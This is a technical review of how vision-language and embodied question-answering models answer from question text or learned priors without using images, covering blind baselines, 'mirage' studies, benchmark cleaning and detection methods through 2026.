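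A second family of methods tries to direct the model to the right part of the image. HINT and SCR, for example, train it to be more sensitive to regions that people marked as relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the choice of regions mattered. (This is the study, also titled *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, that found most of these models' correct answers to be improperly grounded.) They gave both methods the wrong regions on purpose and measured accuracy on VQA-CP:

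| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The differences among the last three rows are not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training helps by making the model rely less on the answer frequencies, whichever image regions the training uses. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which fits this explanation. They then tried a method that uses no regions and penalises the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. Applied to 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% test accuracy.

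Shrestha and colleagues leave open the possibility that directing a model to relevant regions can work, and *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that tests of these methods have been unfair. Researchers often label an object as relevant because it overlaps the right location in the image. In GQA's training set, this gives an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, but only 2.6 of them match in content. If more than half of the regions labeled relevant are actually irrelevant, comparing them with irrelevant regions will understate what good labels could do. HINT and SCR gained eight or nine points with the labels they had, but random labels did equally well, so the original results still don't show that relevant regions helped.

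### Shortcuts that need the image

Even a method that removed the language prior completely would leave other shortcuts. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for them in VQA v2 in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*. They described each training example by the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. A program looked for combinations of words, objects or both that predicted an answer at least 30% of the time. It found about 1.12 million combinations, and roughly 90% of them used both words and objects.

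One rule answers "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it covers. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the image shows someone holding a racket in front of a soccer field.

Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDn scored 63.52% on the full validation set and 33.91% on these counterexamples. They also applied seven bias-reduction methods to UpDn, including *RUBi*. Six had gained between 4 and 20 points on VQA-CP. On the counterexamples, the effects of all seven ranged from a loss of 1.66 points to a gain of 0.50.

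UpDn's 30-point drop probably overstates its reliance on these rules. The counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions, which are the easiest for models, and more unusual questions, which would be difficult even for a model that used no shortcuts. The models' mistakes are more direct evidence of reliance. For some rules, UpDn and a newer model, ViLBERT, gave the rule's answer every time the rule applied, even when that answer was wrong. One of these rules answers "bathroom" when the question asks where a picture was taken and the image contains a toilet. A question-only model gave that answer only 20% of the time. But these examples are few. Of the rules the paper lists as always matching both models' answers, none covers more than 55 validation questions.

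An embodied agent could name rooms in the same way, from one typical object such as a toilet. It would have to find the toilet first, so a blind baseline would not reveal the shortcut.

### What carries over to current models

Most of the models in these experiments chose from a fixed list of answers and learned the task from one dataset. The 2018 EQA agent had a similar design, with a list of 172 answers, so the results apply more directly to early embodied systems than to current VLMs. Estimating how often a current model guesses requires testing that model without the image, rather than relying on these results.

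The VQA-CP design is also hard to repeat because the experimenter must decide which answers are common in training, which nobody can do for a model that has already trained on a large part of the public internet. In 2021, Dancette and colleagues left ViLBERT out of their VQA-CP comparison because of its pretraining. Their counterexamples don't require retraining, but the rules behind them come from VQA v2, and a model with different training data may have learned different shortcuts.

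Balanced pairs transfer better, because a blind model can't answer the question correctly for both images, however it was trained. But the original VQA v2 pairs have been public for years, and a sighted model may have seen the same images with their answers in training. New pairs would avoid this.

The older experiments can identify a cause, which is difficult to do today. Agrawal and colleagues kept the same pool of images and questions, changed which answers were common in training, and saw accuracy fall by more than 20 points. Explanations for the behaviour of current models are usually less certain. *VisionTrap* (2025), for example, asked models visual questions that have no answer and found that several answered anyway and justified their answers. It attributes this to training on large datasets in which every question has an answer. That is plausible, but confirming it would require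 training comparable models with and without unanswerable questions.

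## Current vision-language models tested without the image

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues published a test of leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, on subjects from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them with no picture attached and no mention that one was missing. They used GPT-5 to judge the responses, counting each as a mirage unless it pointed out the missing picture or expressed some uncertainty.

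On average, the models confidently described images they had not been given more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as 98. GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle when asked what tissue a microscope slide showed.

Small changes in prompt wording made models more likely to describe absent pictures. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Consumer chat apps detected the missing picture more often than developer interfaces, but they lost that advantage when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". A robot's software could plausibly send a line like that after its camera had failed.

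Models answering without an image do not always assume the most ordinary case. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image, and it named a disease more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that pictures get into training data because they show something noteworthy, so models invent noteworthy pictures when none is supplied.

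### How much accuracy survives

To find out how often such answers are correct, Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, with and without the visuals. On average, a model's accuracy without them was 70% to 80% of its accuracy with them. This ratio ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was highest on medical ones. The prompts told the models to answer from the image and, on multiple-choice questions, to pick exactly one option, so the scores without visuals measure how well the models can do from the text when they have to answer.

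This ratio gives credit for luck. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and flips a coin without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) also reports a version that subtracts the chance score:

corrected retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

Asadi and colleagues don't report this, but their figures are enough to calculate it for three models on three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions with four options each, so chance is 25%. The other two benchmarks are biomedical, and the table uses 20% as chance for both, on the assumption that all their questions have five options.

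| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
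| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still keep about half of their accuracy above chance. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, keeps a third or less. Its figures also conflict with the paper's claim that, in every case, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. (The counts behind the "without" column may come from a separate run.)

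### Silent omission and instructed guessing

Benchmark builders often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with this prompt and with the image silently left out. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent omission in 23 of 30 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in five, and tied in two. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

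A blind model's score is only a lower bound on B, the best accuracy possible without looking. If a model scores higher when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image than when it tells the model to guess, the told-to-guess score is the looser bound, and a benchmark builder who relies on it will keep questions that the model can answer from the text. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still scores 47.9% on the rest without the images, nearly twice the chance score. The blind scores reported for EQA benchmarks may also understate how well a model can do without looking.

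The reason the scores differ is less clear. Asadi and colleagues propose that a model reasons openly from the question when told to guess, but also picks up hidden patterns in how the benchmark was written when it behaves as if it had an image. They describe this interpretation as an inference. The comparison covers one model and one wording, and the extra instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers by itself.

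Newer models complicate the comparison because some of them decline to answer. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results. The builders had checked that the questions needed their images. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, and the average fell from 35.5% to 21.0%. (For ten of the models, the questions also differed slightly between the two runs, so the size of the drop is approximate.)

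Overall, the models declined to answer because of the missing image in only 9.2% of cases. The rate was higher for GPT-5.6 Sol (15.0%), GPT-6 Astra (48.0%), GPT-6.1 Sol (48.5%) and Grok 4.7 (51.2%), but Kimi K3.1 Pro, also a recent model, declined only 8.8% of the time. These figures understate how often models detected that the image was missing, because the prompt asked for an answer and a guess with a warning about the image counted as an ordinary answer.

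Han and colleagues score a withheld answer as wrong, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't have scored above 52% without images. For a model like this, leaving out the image without telling the model may give the lower of the two scores, the opposite of the result for GPT-5.1. A blind baseline should therefore use both prompts and report withheld answers separately.

### Training a text-only model on the benchmark

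Training can reveal more of what a model can guess without the image than prompting alone. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model received 100,000 questions and answers but no X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

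The result is strong evidence against the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the frontier models were guessing. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, an advantage the radiologists did not have. The same advantage explains why the blind network of 2015 beat people who guessed about indoor photographs.

Many benchmarks have no training set, so Brown and colleagues split the test questions into five folds and score the model on each fold in turn after training it on the other four. This raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on all of VSI-Bench, including the questions with numerical answers, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, which asks about still images. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, the model could learn which objects are usually the answer. Books were closer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, while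 a bookcase was closer in none of the 42 questions that included one.

A random split may exaggerate what a model can learn, because VSI-Bench has several questions about each scene, and training on one could help with another. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all the questions about a scene in the same fold. The score of a simpler model, a random forest using hand-made features of the text, fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because it did worse on questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned also applied to scenes it had not trained on.

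Models can answer many of a benchmark's questions without vision even when training on the benchmark adds little. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 0.7 points, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from earlier training. Prompting a capable model tests for guessing from such knowledge, while training on the folds tests for guessing from patterns specific to the benchmark.

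### Removing the questions that models can guess

An obvious response is to delete the guessable questions. Asadi and colleagues do this with a procedure called B-Clean. They run every model in a comparison without images, delete each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and compare the models with images on what is left. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
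|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and the other two swapped places. The new gaps between those two are small, about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative than the swap.

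If three models picked independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). With five options, the figure is 49%. B-Clean deletes questions that models guess correctly along with those they can answer from the text, so we can't conclude that three quarters of the questions don't need the image.

The procedure also selects questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image. A model that repeated its blind answers would score zero on them, so even a modest score shows that the images changed some answers. But GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below chance, which suggests that it often kept its wrong blind answer after seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

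Brown and colleagues' automated method scores each question by how well the text-only model did on it, deletes the highest-scoring batch, retrains the model and repeats. To control for the effect of having fewer questions, they compare the result with deleting the same number at random. They did not use this method to make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version of VSI-Bench they released. Instead, they wrote filters by hand for each question type, which removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions.

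They tested this version on the video model they had trained with VSI-Bench's templates. Its blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its sighted score from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting questions at random left the gap at 12.4, while the automated method widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 when it deleted the same share of questions.

Brown and colleagues state several limits. The gap widened substantially for only two models, those with the highest initial blind scores. The filters changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Deleting questions can create new patterns among the rest, and the researchers did not repeat the training test on the finished version. Their two diagnostic programs flagged largely different questions, so the result of automated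 pruning depends on the program used.

### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

Ordinary training does little to prevent mirages. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss L is

L(ignores image) − L(uses image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains, given the question Q or the question and image V. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds. If 90% of fridges are white and a photograph always settles the colour, ignoring the photograph costs 0.47 bits per question. If 99% are white, it costs 0.08 bits, so training barely penalises a model that doesn't look. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in them teaches a model to decline.

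Three studies from 2026 try to detect or remove the behaviour. *Mirage Probes* looks for it in models' internal activations. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, check whether the image matches the question before the model's answer goes out. Ahmed and colleagues retrain the models. All three use the word "mirage", but they count different things:

| Study | What the model receives | What counts as a mirage |
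|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | No image | An answer with no doubt and no mention of the missing image |
| *Mirage Probes* | The correct image | The same answer, in similar words, as without the image |
| Miah and colleagues | A correct, wrong or black image | A wrong or black image that passes the check, as a share of all inputs |
| Ahmed and colleagues | A wrong or black image | A response that neither flags the problem nor describes the image actually shown |

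*Mirage Probes* comes closest to testing whether a model uses the image it is given. The study rewords each question in ways that sometimes change the model's behaviour, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations to tell mirage-like responses from the rest. For Qwen3-32B-VL, probes using one set of activations were right 57% to 72% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using only the text of the responses was right 45% to 59% of the time. Probes that also used activations from a run without the image reached 76% to 96%, but their task was easier because that run helps determine the label.

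*Mirage Probes* can label a grounded answer as mirage-like. A model that looks at a white fridge and answers "white" may give the same answer when it guesses without the image, and the study would then count the response with the image as mirage-like, although it is grounded. The study acknowledges that its labels are approximate and its evidence correlational, so it suggests only as a hypothesis that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and one in which it forms an internal stand-in for the picture.

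Miah and colleagues check whether an image is relevant to the question using CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in the same space. They measure how closely parts of the image match the question at each layer of CLIP, because the match tends to strengthen in later layers when the image is relevant. In their test, a quarter of the inputs had the correct image, and the rest had a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind. The mirage rate is the share of all inputs that a system answers without the correct image, so a system that answered everything would have a rate of 75%. The 14 models they tested had rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The check reduced this to 7.5%, which means one in ten of the unsuitable images still passed it.

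In ReXVQA, the check did no better than chance at distinguishing the right chest X-ray from another chest X-ray, scoring 0.497 where chance is 0.5. This is discouraging for EQA, since an agent's irrelevant frames usually come from the same house as the relevant ones. The check also cannot show whether the model used a relevant image once it had one.

Ahmed and colleagues first train part of the model to match questions with their correct images. They then train it on each question with the correct image, a black image and two kinds of wrong image, teaching it to decline unless the image is correct. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. But the models also sometimes declined when they had the correct image. In four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this happened 3.5–25.0% of the time, and most often in the runs with the fewest mirages.

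Comparisons between training sets show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to be trained on wrong images to learn to decline on them. Training it only on questions with correct images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images taught it to decline on black images, but it still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images. Adding questions that the correct image couldn't answer, with refusals as the target, left the overall rate at 77.3%. Human checks suggest that the automated judge overcounts mirages, though they rank the model versions in the same order.

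### Images that contradict common knowledge

Even when a model is given a relevant image, it may answer from its priors instead. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers fit the unaltered version instead.

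The averages combine different tasks. Models gave the right number of legs 2.12% of the time and scored 50.87%, about chance, on yes/no questions about optical illusions. One task used grids invented for the study, where the expected answer came from the surrounding cells rather than general knowledge. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of the pictures were hard for them too.

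In the leg-counting test, the models' vision components captured the number of legs, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of those components, and it identified the leg count with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that the familiar setting helped to trigger the usual answer.

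A blind test would miss this shortcut, just as it would miss the older models' use of a racket to answer "tennis", because both depend on the image. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal, so the model has to recognise the puma in the picture before it can recall that pumas have four legs. An EQA agent could similarly recognise a kitchen and then list what kitchens usually contain.

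Later tests found the same pattern in more models, with different error rates. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on counting questions about synthetic images. Accuracy was 91.6% when the count was the usual one and 49.5% when it was not, and most errors gave the usual count. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 followed the prior on 84.5% of altered counting images but only 14.5% of altered industrial images. A single average would hide how much one model's reliance on the prior varies by task.

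### What removing the image can't show

Current models do use images, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim otherwise. In the nine comparisons in the first table above, models scored 17 to 40 points higher with images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered scores on its basic questions by 34 to 61 points. Researchers can also write questions that a strong model can't guess. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times, about what luck would produce on questions with two possible answers.

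A large drop in accuracy without images shows that a model uses them, but not how many it uses. *ASTERISM* (2026) took questions that come with several images and measured what share of the accuracy gain from seeing all the images a model could get from just one. The median share across 23 models was 80% on questions it excluded as answerable from a single image, and 18% on the questions it kept. Removing every image from the excluded questions would have lowered accuracy and made them look like valid visual questions, even though most of the images added little. An EQA model that receives 50 frames from a tour could likewise depend on one of them and ignore the rest.

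A small drop in accuracy without the image is just as hard to interpret, because the image and the language prior often support the same answer unless someone alters the image, as Vo and colleagues did.

An embodied agent also seldom lacks an image altogether. The agent that stops in the hallway has a clear picture of the hallway, but the kettle isn't in it. The closest match in these studies is a test that gives the model an image of the right kind, but not the one the question is about. Before retraining, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 73.9% of black images and 37.5% of these mismatched images. A test with blank frames could therefore substantially overstate how often such an agent would answer as if it had seen the kettle.

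## Question-only baselines in embodied question answering

Blind baselines for EQA appeared in the same year as the task. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained two simple programs on the questions and answers in EQA v1, without any images. In most conditions, these programs were more accurate than agents that had moved through the houses.

### A lookup table and an average of word vectors

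The simpler program looks the question up. It searches the training set for the same question, or for the one that shares the most words if there is no exact match, and gives the most common answer to it. The other program represents each word as a vector of 100 numbers, averages the vectors and passes the result to a linear classifier:

h = (1/n) Σ_i e(w_i)

p(a | q) = softmax(W h)_a

Here e(w_i) is the vector for the i-th of the question's n words, W holds the classifier's weights, and softmax turns the scores for the possible answers into probabilities. Averaging discards word order, so shuffling the question's words would not change the program's answer.

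The agents in the comparison came from Das and colleagues. PACMAN is the agent from their original paper, and NMC is a later one that breaks the search into subgoals. Both learned by imitating expert demonstrations and then improved by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They started 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object. The starting point makes no difference to a blind program, so its accuracy is the same in every column:

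| Method | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, imitation only | 48.48% | 40.59% | 39.87% |
| PACMAN, with reinforcement learning | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| NMC, imitation only | 43.14% | 41.96% | 38.74% |
| NMC, with reinforcement learning | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |
| Most common answer in the dataset | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| PACMAN's question encoder alone | 46.07% | 46.07% | 46.07% |
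| Lookup | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| Averaged word vectors | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |

Both blind programs scored higher than the best agent when it started 30 or 50 steps away, and lower only when it started 10 steps away. With 933 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so gaps of two to four points could be due to chance, but the word-vector program's six-point lead from 50 steps is probably too large for that.

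The word-vector program scored about 33 points more than always giving the dataset's most common answer. Anand and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the dataset. First, although the test houses are new, only six of the 933 test questions don't appear in training. Second, the answers to a given question are skewed, even after Das and colleagues used an entropy filter to remove the most predictable questions. A program can therefore learn the usual answer to each question.

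Even a much stricter filter might not have prevented this. If one answer is correct in half the houses and three others split the rest equally, the normalised entropy is 0.90, yet a program that always gives the most common answer is right half the time.

The word-vector program correctly answered 53.31% of colour questions and 51.72% of location questions, but only 9.09% of questions about what is on, above, below or next to an object. Those questions made up just 2.44% of the training set and their answers vary more, so the program had little skew in the answers to learn.

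### Frames that made the answers worse

Anand and colleagues conclude that the agents were not using the environment effectively, and that it even hampered them. PACMAN's question encoder alone answered 46.07% of questions correctly. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower, at 40.76%, for the full agent, which also had a camera and moved through the house from 50 steps away.

The images could improve answers when the view was good. When the researchers gave the same kind of encoder the last five frames of the shortest path to the object, accuracy rose to 55.9%. A version with averaged word vectors reached 56.5%, about six points better than without frames. The answering module lost more than that gain when it depended on the agent's own navigation.

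Wu and colleagues partly explain the loss by a mismatch between training and testing. The answering module trains on frames from the correct route, but in the test it receives whatever the agent saw last. If the agent has stopped in front of the wrong wall, the module bases its answer on that wall. They therefore mix in frames from their model's own navigation as training goes on. They argue that the main bottleneck is that agents in unfamiliar houses rarely reach a point from which they can see the object. They also tried placing a few objects, such as a mailbox, in each new house and letting the agent practise first on questions about their colour. This brought agents that started 30 or 50 steps away notably closer to their targets.

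### Removing one input at a time

A question-only test covers one way of doing without an input. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, took published models for three tasks, kept their architecture, and replaced the images, the language or both with zeros. For EQA, they gave the answering module frames from the correct route, so navigation could not affect the result:

| Input | EQA accuracy |
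|---|---|
| Question and frames | 64.0% |
| Question only | 48.8% |
| Frames only | 44.2% |
| Most common answer | 19.8% |

Adding the frames to the question raised the score by about 15 points here, compared with six to ten in the tests by Anand and colleagues. How much a good view helps on EQA v1 is therefore uncertain, but the gain was well above zero in both papers.

The third row is more surprising than the second, because a model that isn't given the question still answers correctly 44% of the time. Thomason and colleagues explain that it picks out the most noticeable colours and basic features of the room, which narrows down the likely answers. The choice of frames probably helps too, since they come from the end of a route to the object the question is about and so give the model some information about the question.

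In the second task, IQUAD V1, the builders randomised the scenes, which left a question-only model nothing to exploit. The questions ask whether an object is present, how many there are (from zero to three), or whether one object is in another. With only the question, the model scored 41.7%, exactly the average of the chance rates for the three types. It scored at most 43.5% with only the scene and at least 88% with both. However, the scene was given as a map with the true location of every object instead of camera images, so the result doesn't show that an agent with a camera could answer most of the questions.

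The same tests suggest that the navigation was poor. From 30 steps away, an EQA agent that never received the question finished 4.11 metres from the target on average, and the full agent finished 4.17 metres away. From 10 steps away, an agent given only its previous action, without images or the question, finished closer than the full agent (0.89 metres against 0.97), but it did worse than the full agent from 30 and 50 steps.

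The third task was to follow written directions through real buildings. In buildings not used for training, a model without images reached the destination 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full model. When the models trained on routes they had chosen themselves, the full model did better, reaching the destination 21.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the model without images.

### No images, wrong images and noise

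Later work repeated the test on a different dataset, MP3D-EQA, which uses scans of real homes instead of designed ones. It has questions about the colours of objects and the rooms they are in, with 35 possible answers. Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022), in *Look and Answer the Question*, trained the 2018 answering module on it with and without images. They then gave the sighted version images that were wrong or empty:

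| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images | Correct images | 38.0% |
| Question only | Question only | 36.2% |
| Black images | Black images | 32.3% |
| Correct images | Images from another episode | 26.6% |
| Correct images | Black images | 24.6% |
| Correct images | Random noise | 21.1% |

A model trained without images scored less than two points below one trained with them, but the model trained with images lost 11 to 17 points when they were wrong or missing. These rows are consistent because the sighted model had learned to depend on its images, even though another model could get most of the same benefit from the question. PACMAN's poor results from 50 steps fit this pattern, since irrelevant frames were worse for it than no frames.

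The set also appears to contain only 130 distinct questions, each repeated from 15 starting points. That count fits the share of each question type reported in *There's a Microwave in the Hallway* (Emampoor, 2022), a master's thesis from Gothenburg on the same model and data. If so, the gap between 38.0% and 36.2% amounts to two or three questions, and the question-only model's lead on location questions, 27.8% to 22.2%, is one question out of 18. Only the losses from wrong or missing images are large enough to rely on.

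Emampoor also tried giving the model better visual information. The model usually receives the last five frames of the route, which are nearly identical. Turning the camera left, right, up and down at the end of the route raised accuracy from 38.0% to 40.5%. Replacing the usual five frames with object-detector features from the final frame alone raised accuracy on location questions from 22.2% to 37.4% but lowered it on plain colour questions from 52.8% to 42.0%. The location gain is less than three questions out of 18, so it is only weak evidence that the original model's vision limited its accuracy.

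Part of the problem was the dataset's reference answers. Its colour names come mostly from a list of 22 colours chosen for maximum contrast in uses such as coding graphs, and it distinguishes "white" from "off-white" and "grey" from "slate grey", although the same wall could match either name in a pair depending on the light. In one example, the model's answer for the colour of a sofa is "tan". The picture shows a tan sofa beside a yellow armchair, but the reference answer is "yellow", apparently because someone labelled the armchair as a sofa. A model gets no credit for correctly identifying what is in the picture in cases like this, which makes vision seem less useful than it is.

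### OpenEQA's blind and sighted scores in 2024

OpenEQA removed several of these problems. People wrote its 1,636 questions after watching tours of more than 180 real places, the answers are free text, and there is no training set to look them up in. Majumdar and colleagues gave the blind models three worked examples and told them to guess if the question didn't contain enough information. In one example, the question is whether a door is open or closed, and the answer is "open", with an explanation that the choice was random.

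The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer, so they are not percentages of correct answers. When a sighted model declined to answer, the researchers substituted a blind model's guess.

| Setting | Blind GPT-4 | GPT-4 with image captions | GPT-4V | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tours, all places | 33.5 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 86.8 |
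| Recorded tours, explorable houses only | 35.5 | 40.0 | 46.6 | 85.1 |
| Active setting, same houses | 35.5 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 |

GPT-4V, the strongest sighted model in the study, received the frames directly. On recorded tours it scored 16 points above blind GPT-4, about seven times the standard error of the difference. In the active setting the gap was 6.3 points, less than twice the standard error. The active comparison is also rough, because GPT-4V answered only 184 of the 557 questions.

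The last two rows use the same houses, so comparing them shows the effect of exploration. GPT-4V was 11 points ahead of the blind model when someone else had chosen the views, and about six points ahead when it relied on an automatic explorer. That explorer covered the whole house regardless of the question, so many of its frames were irrelevant. GPT-4 given a list of detected objects and their positions scored 34.4 in the active setting, slightly below blind GPT-4.

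Averages hide large differences between kinds of question. The supplement to the paper gives the scores on recorded tours for GPT-4 with and without captions:

| Category | Blind GPT-4 | With captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 15.4 | 36.5 | 21.1 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 31.5 | 45.8 | 14.3 |
| Locating objects | 20.3 | 31.9 | 11.6 |
| World knowledge | 34.2 | 44.8 | 10.6 |
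| Object state, such as open or closed | 51.0 | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| Spatial understanding | 31.4 | 36.1 | 4.7 |
| Function, such as how to cool a room | 52.2 | 54.8 | 2.6 |

Each category has only about 230 questions, so the three smallest gains could be chance. In two of these categories, the blind model is already fairly good, because questions about an object's state often have two possible answers and a question about cooling a room has sensible answers that apply almost anywhere. The blind model is not good at spatial questions, such as which way to turn from the couch to find the kitchen, so vision has plenty of room to help there, but captions added little.

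Lists of objects with 3D coordinates did no better than captions on spatial questions, so the poor scores may not be due only to how badly captions convey a layout. When Majumdar and colleagues removed the positions and sizes from the lists, the scores hardly changed, so the models apparently couldn't use coordinates written as text. The researchers also report that agents with direct access to the images often did no better than blind models on these questions.

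### Scores since then

Sighted models have improved a great deal. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (Al Mdfaa, Lukina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a tour into a graph of objects and answers questions from the graph. It scored 55.2 on OpenEQA's recorded tours, which the paper puts at roughly 72% of Gemini 3 Flash's score. That implies Gemini 3 Flash scored about 77, within ten points of the human score.

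Scores in the active setting have risen too. *ReEXplore* (2025) reached 58.3 with GPT-4o, and *HIMM* (2026) raised a score of 58.3 to 65.6 by giving the agent a long-term memory. Comparisons with 2024 are approximate because both papers use GPT-4o as the judge instead of the original model, and some researchers test on fewer questions. *FAST-EQA* (2026), for example, uses a released subset of 184 questions instead of the full 557.

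Smaller models can still score close to the old blind baseline. *ReEXplore* reports 39.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before its improvements and 46.2 after, while blind GPT-4 had scored 35.5. Questions about recorded tours are still not easy in general. On a newer set in *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 57.67, compared with 85.89 for people.

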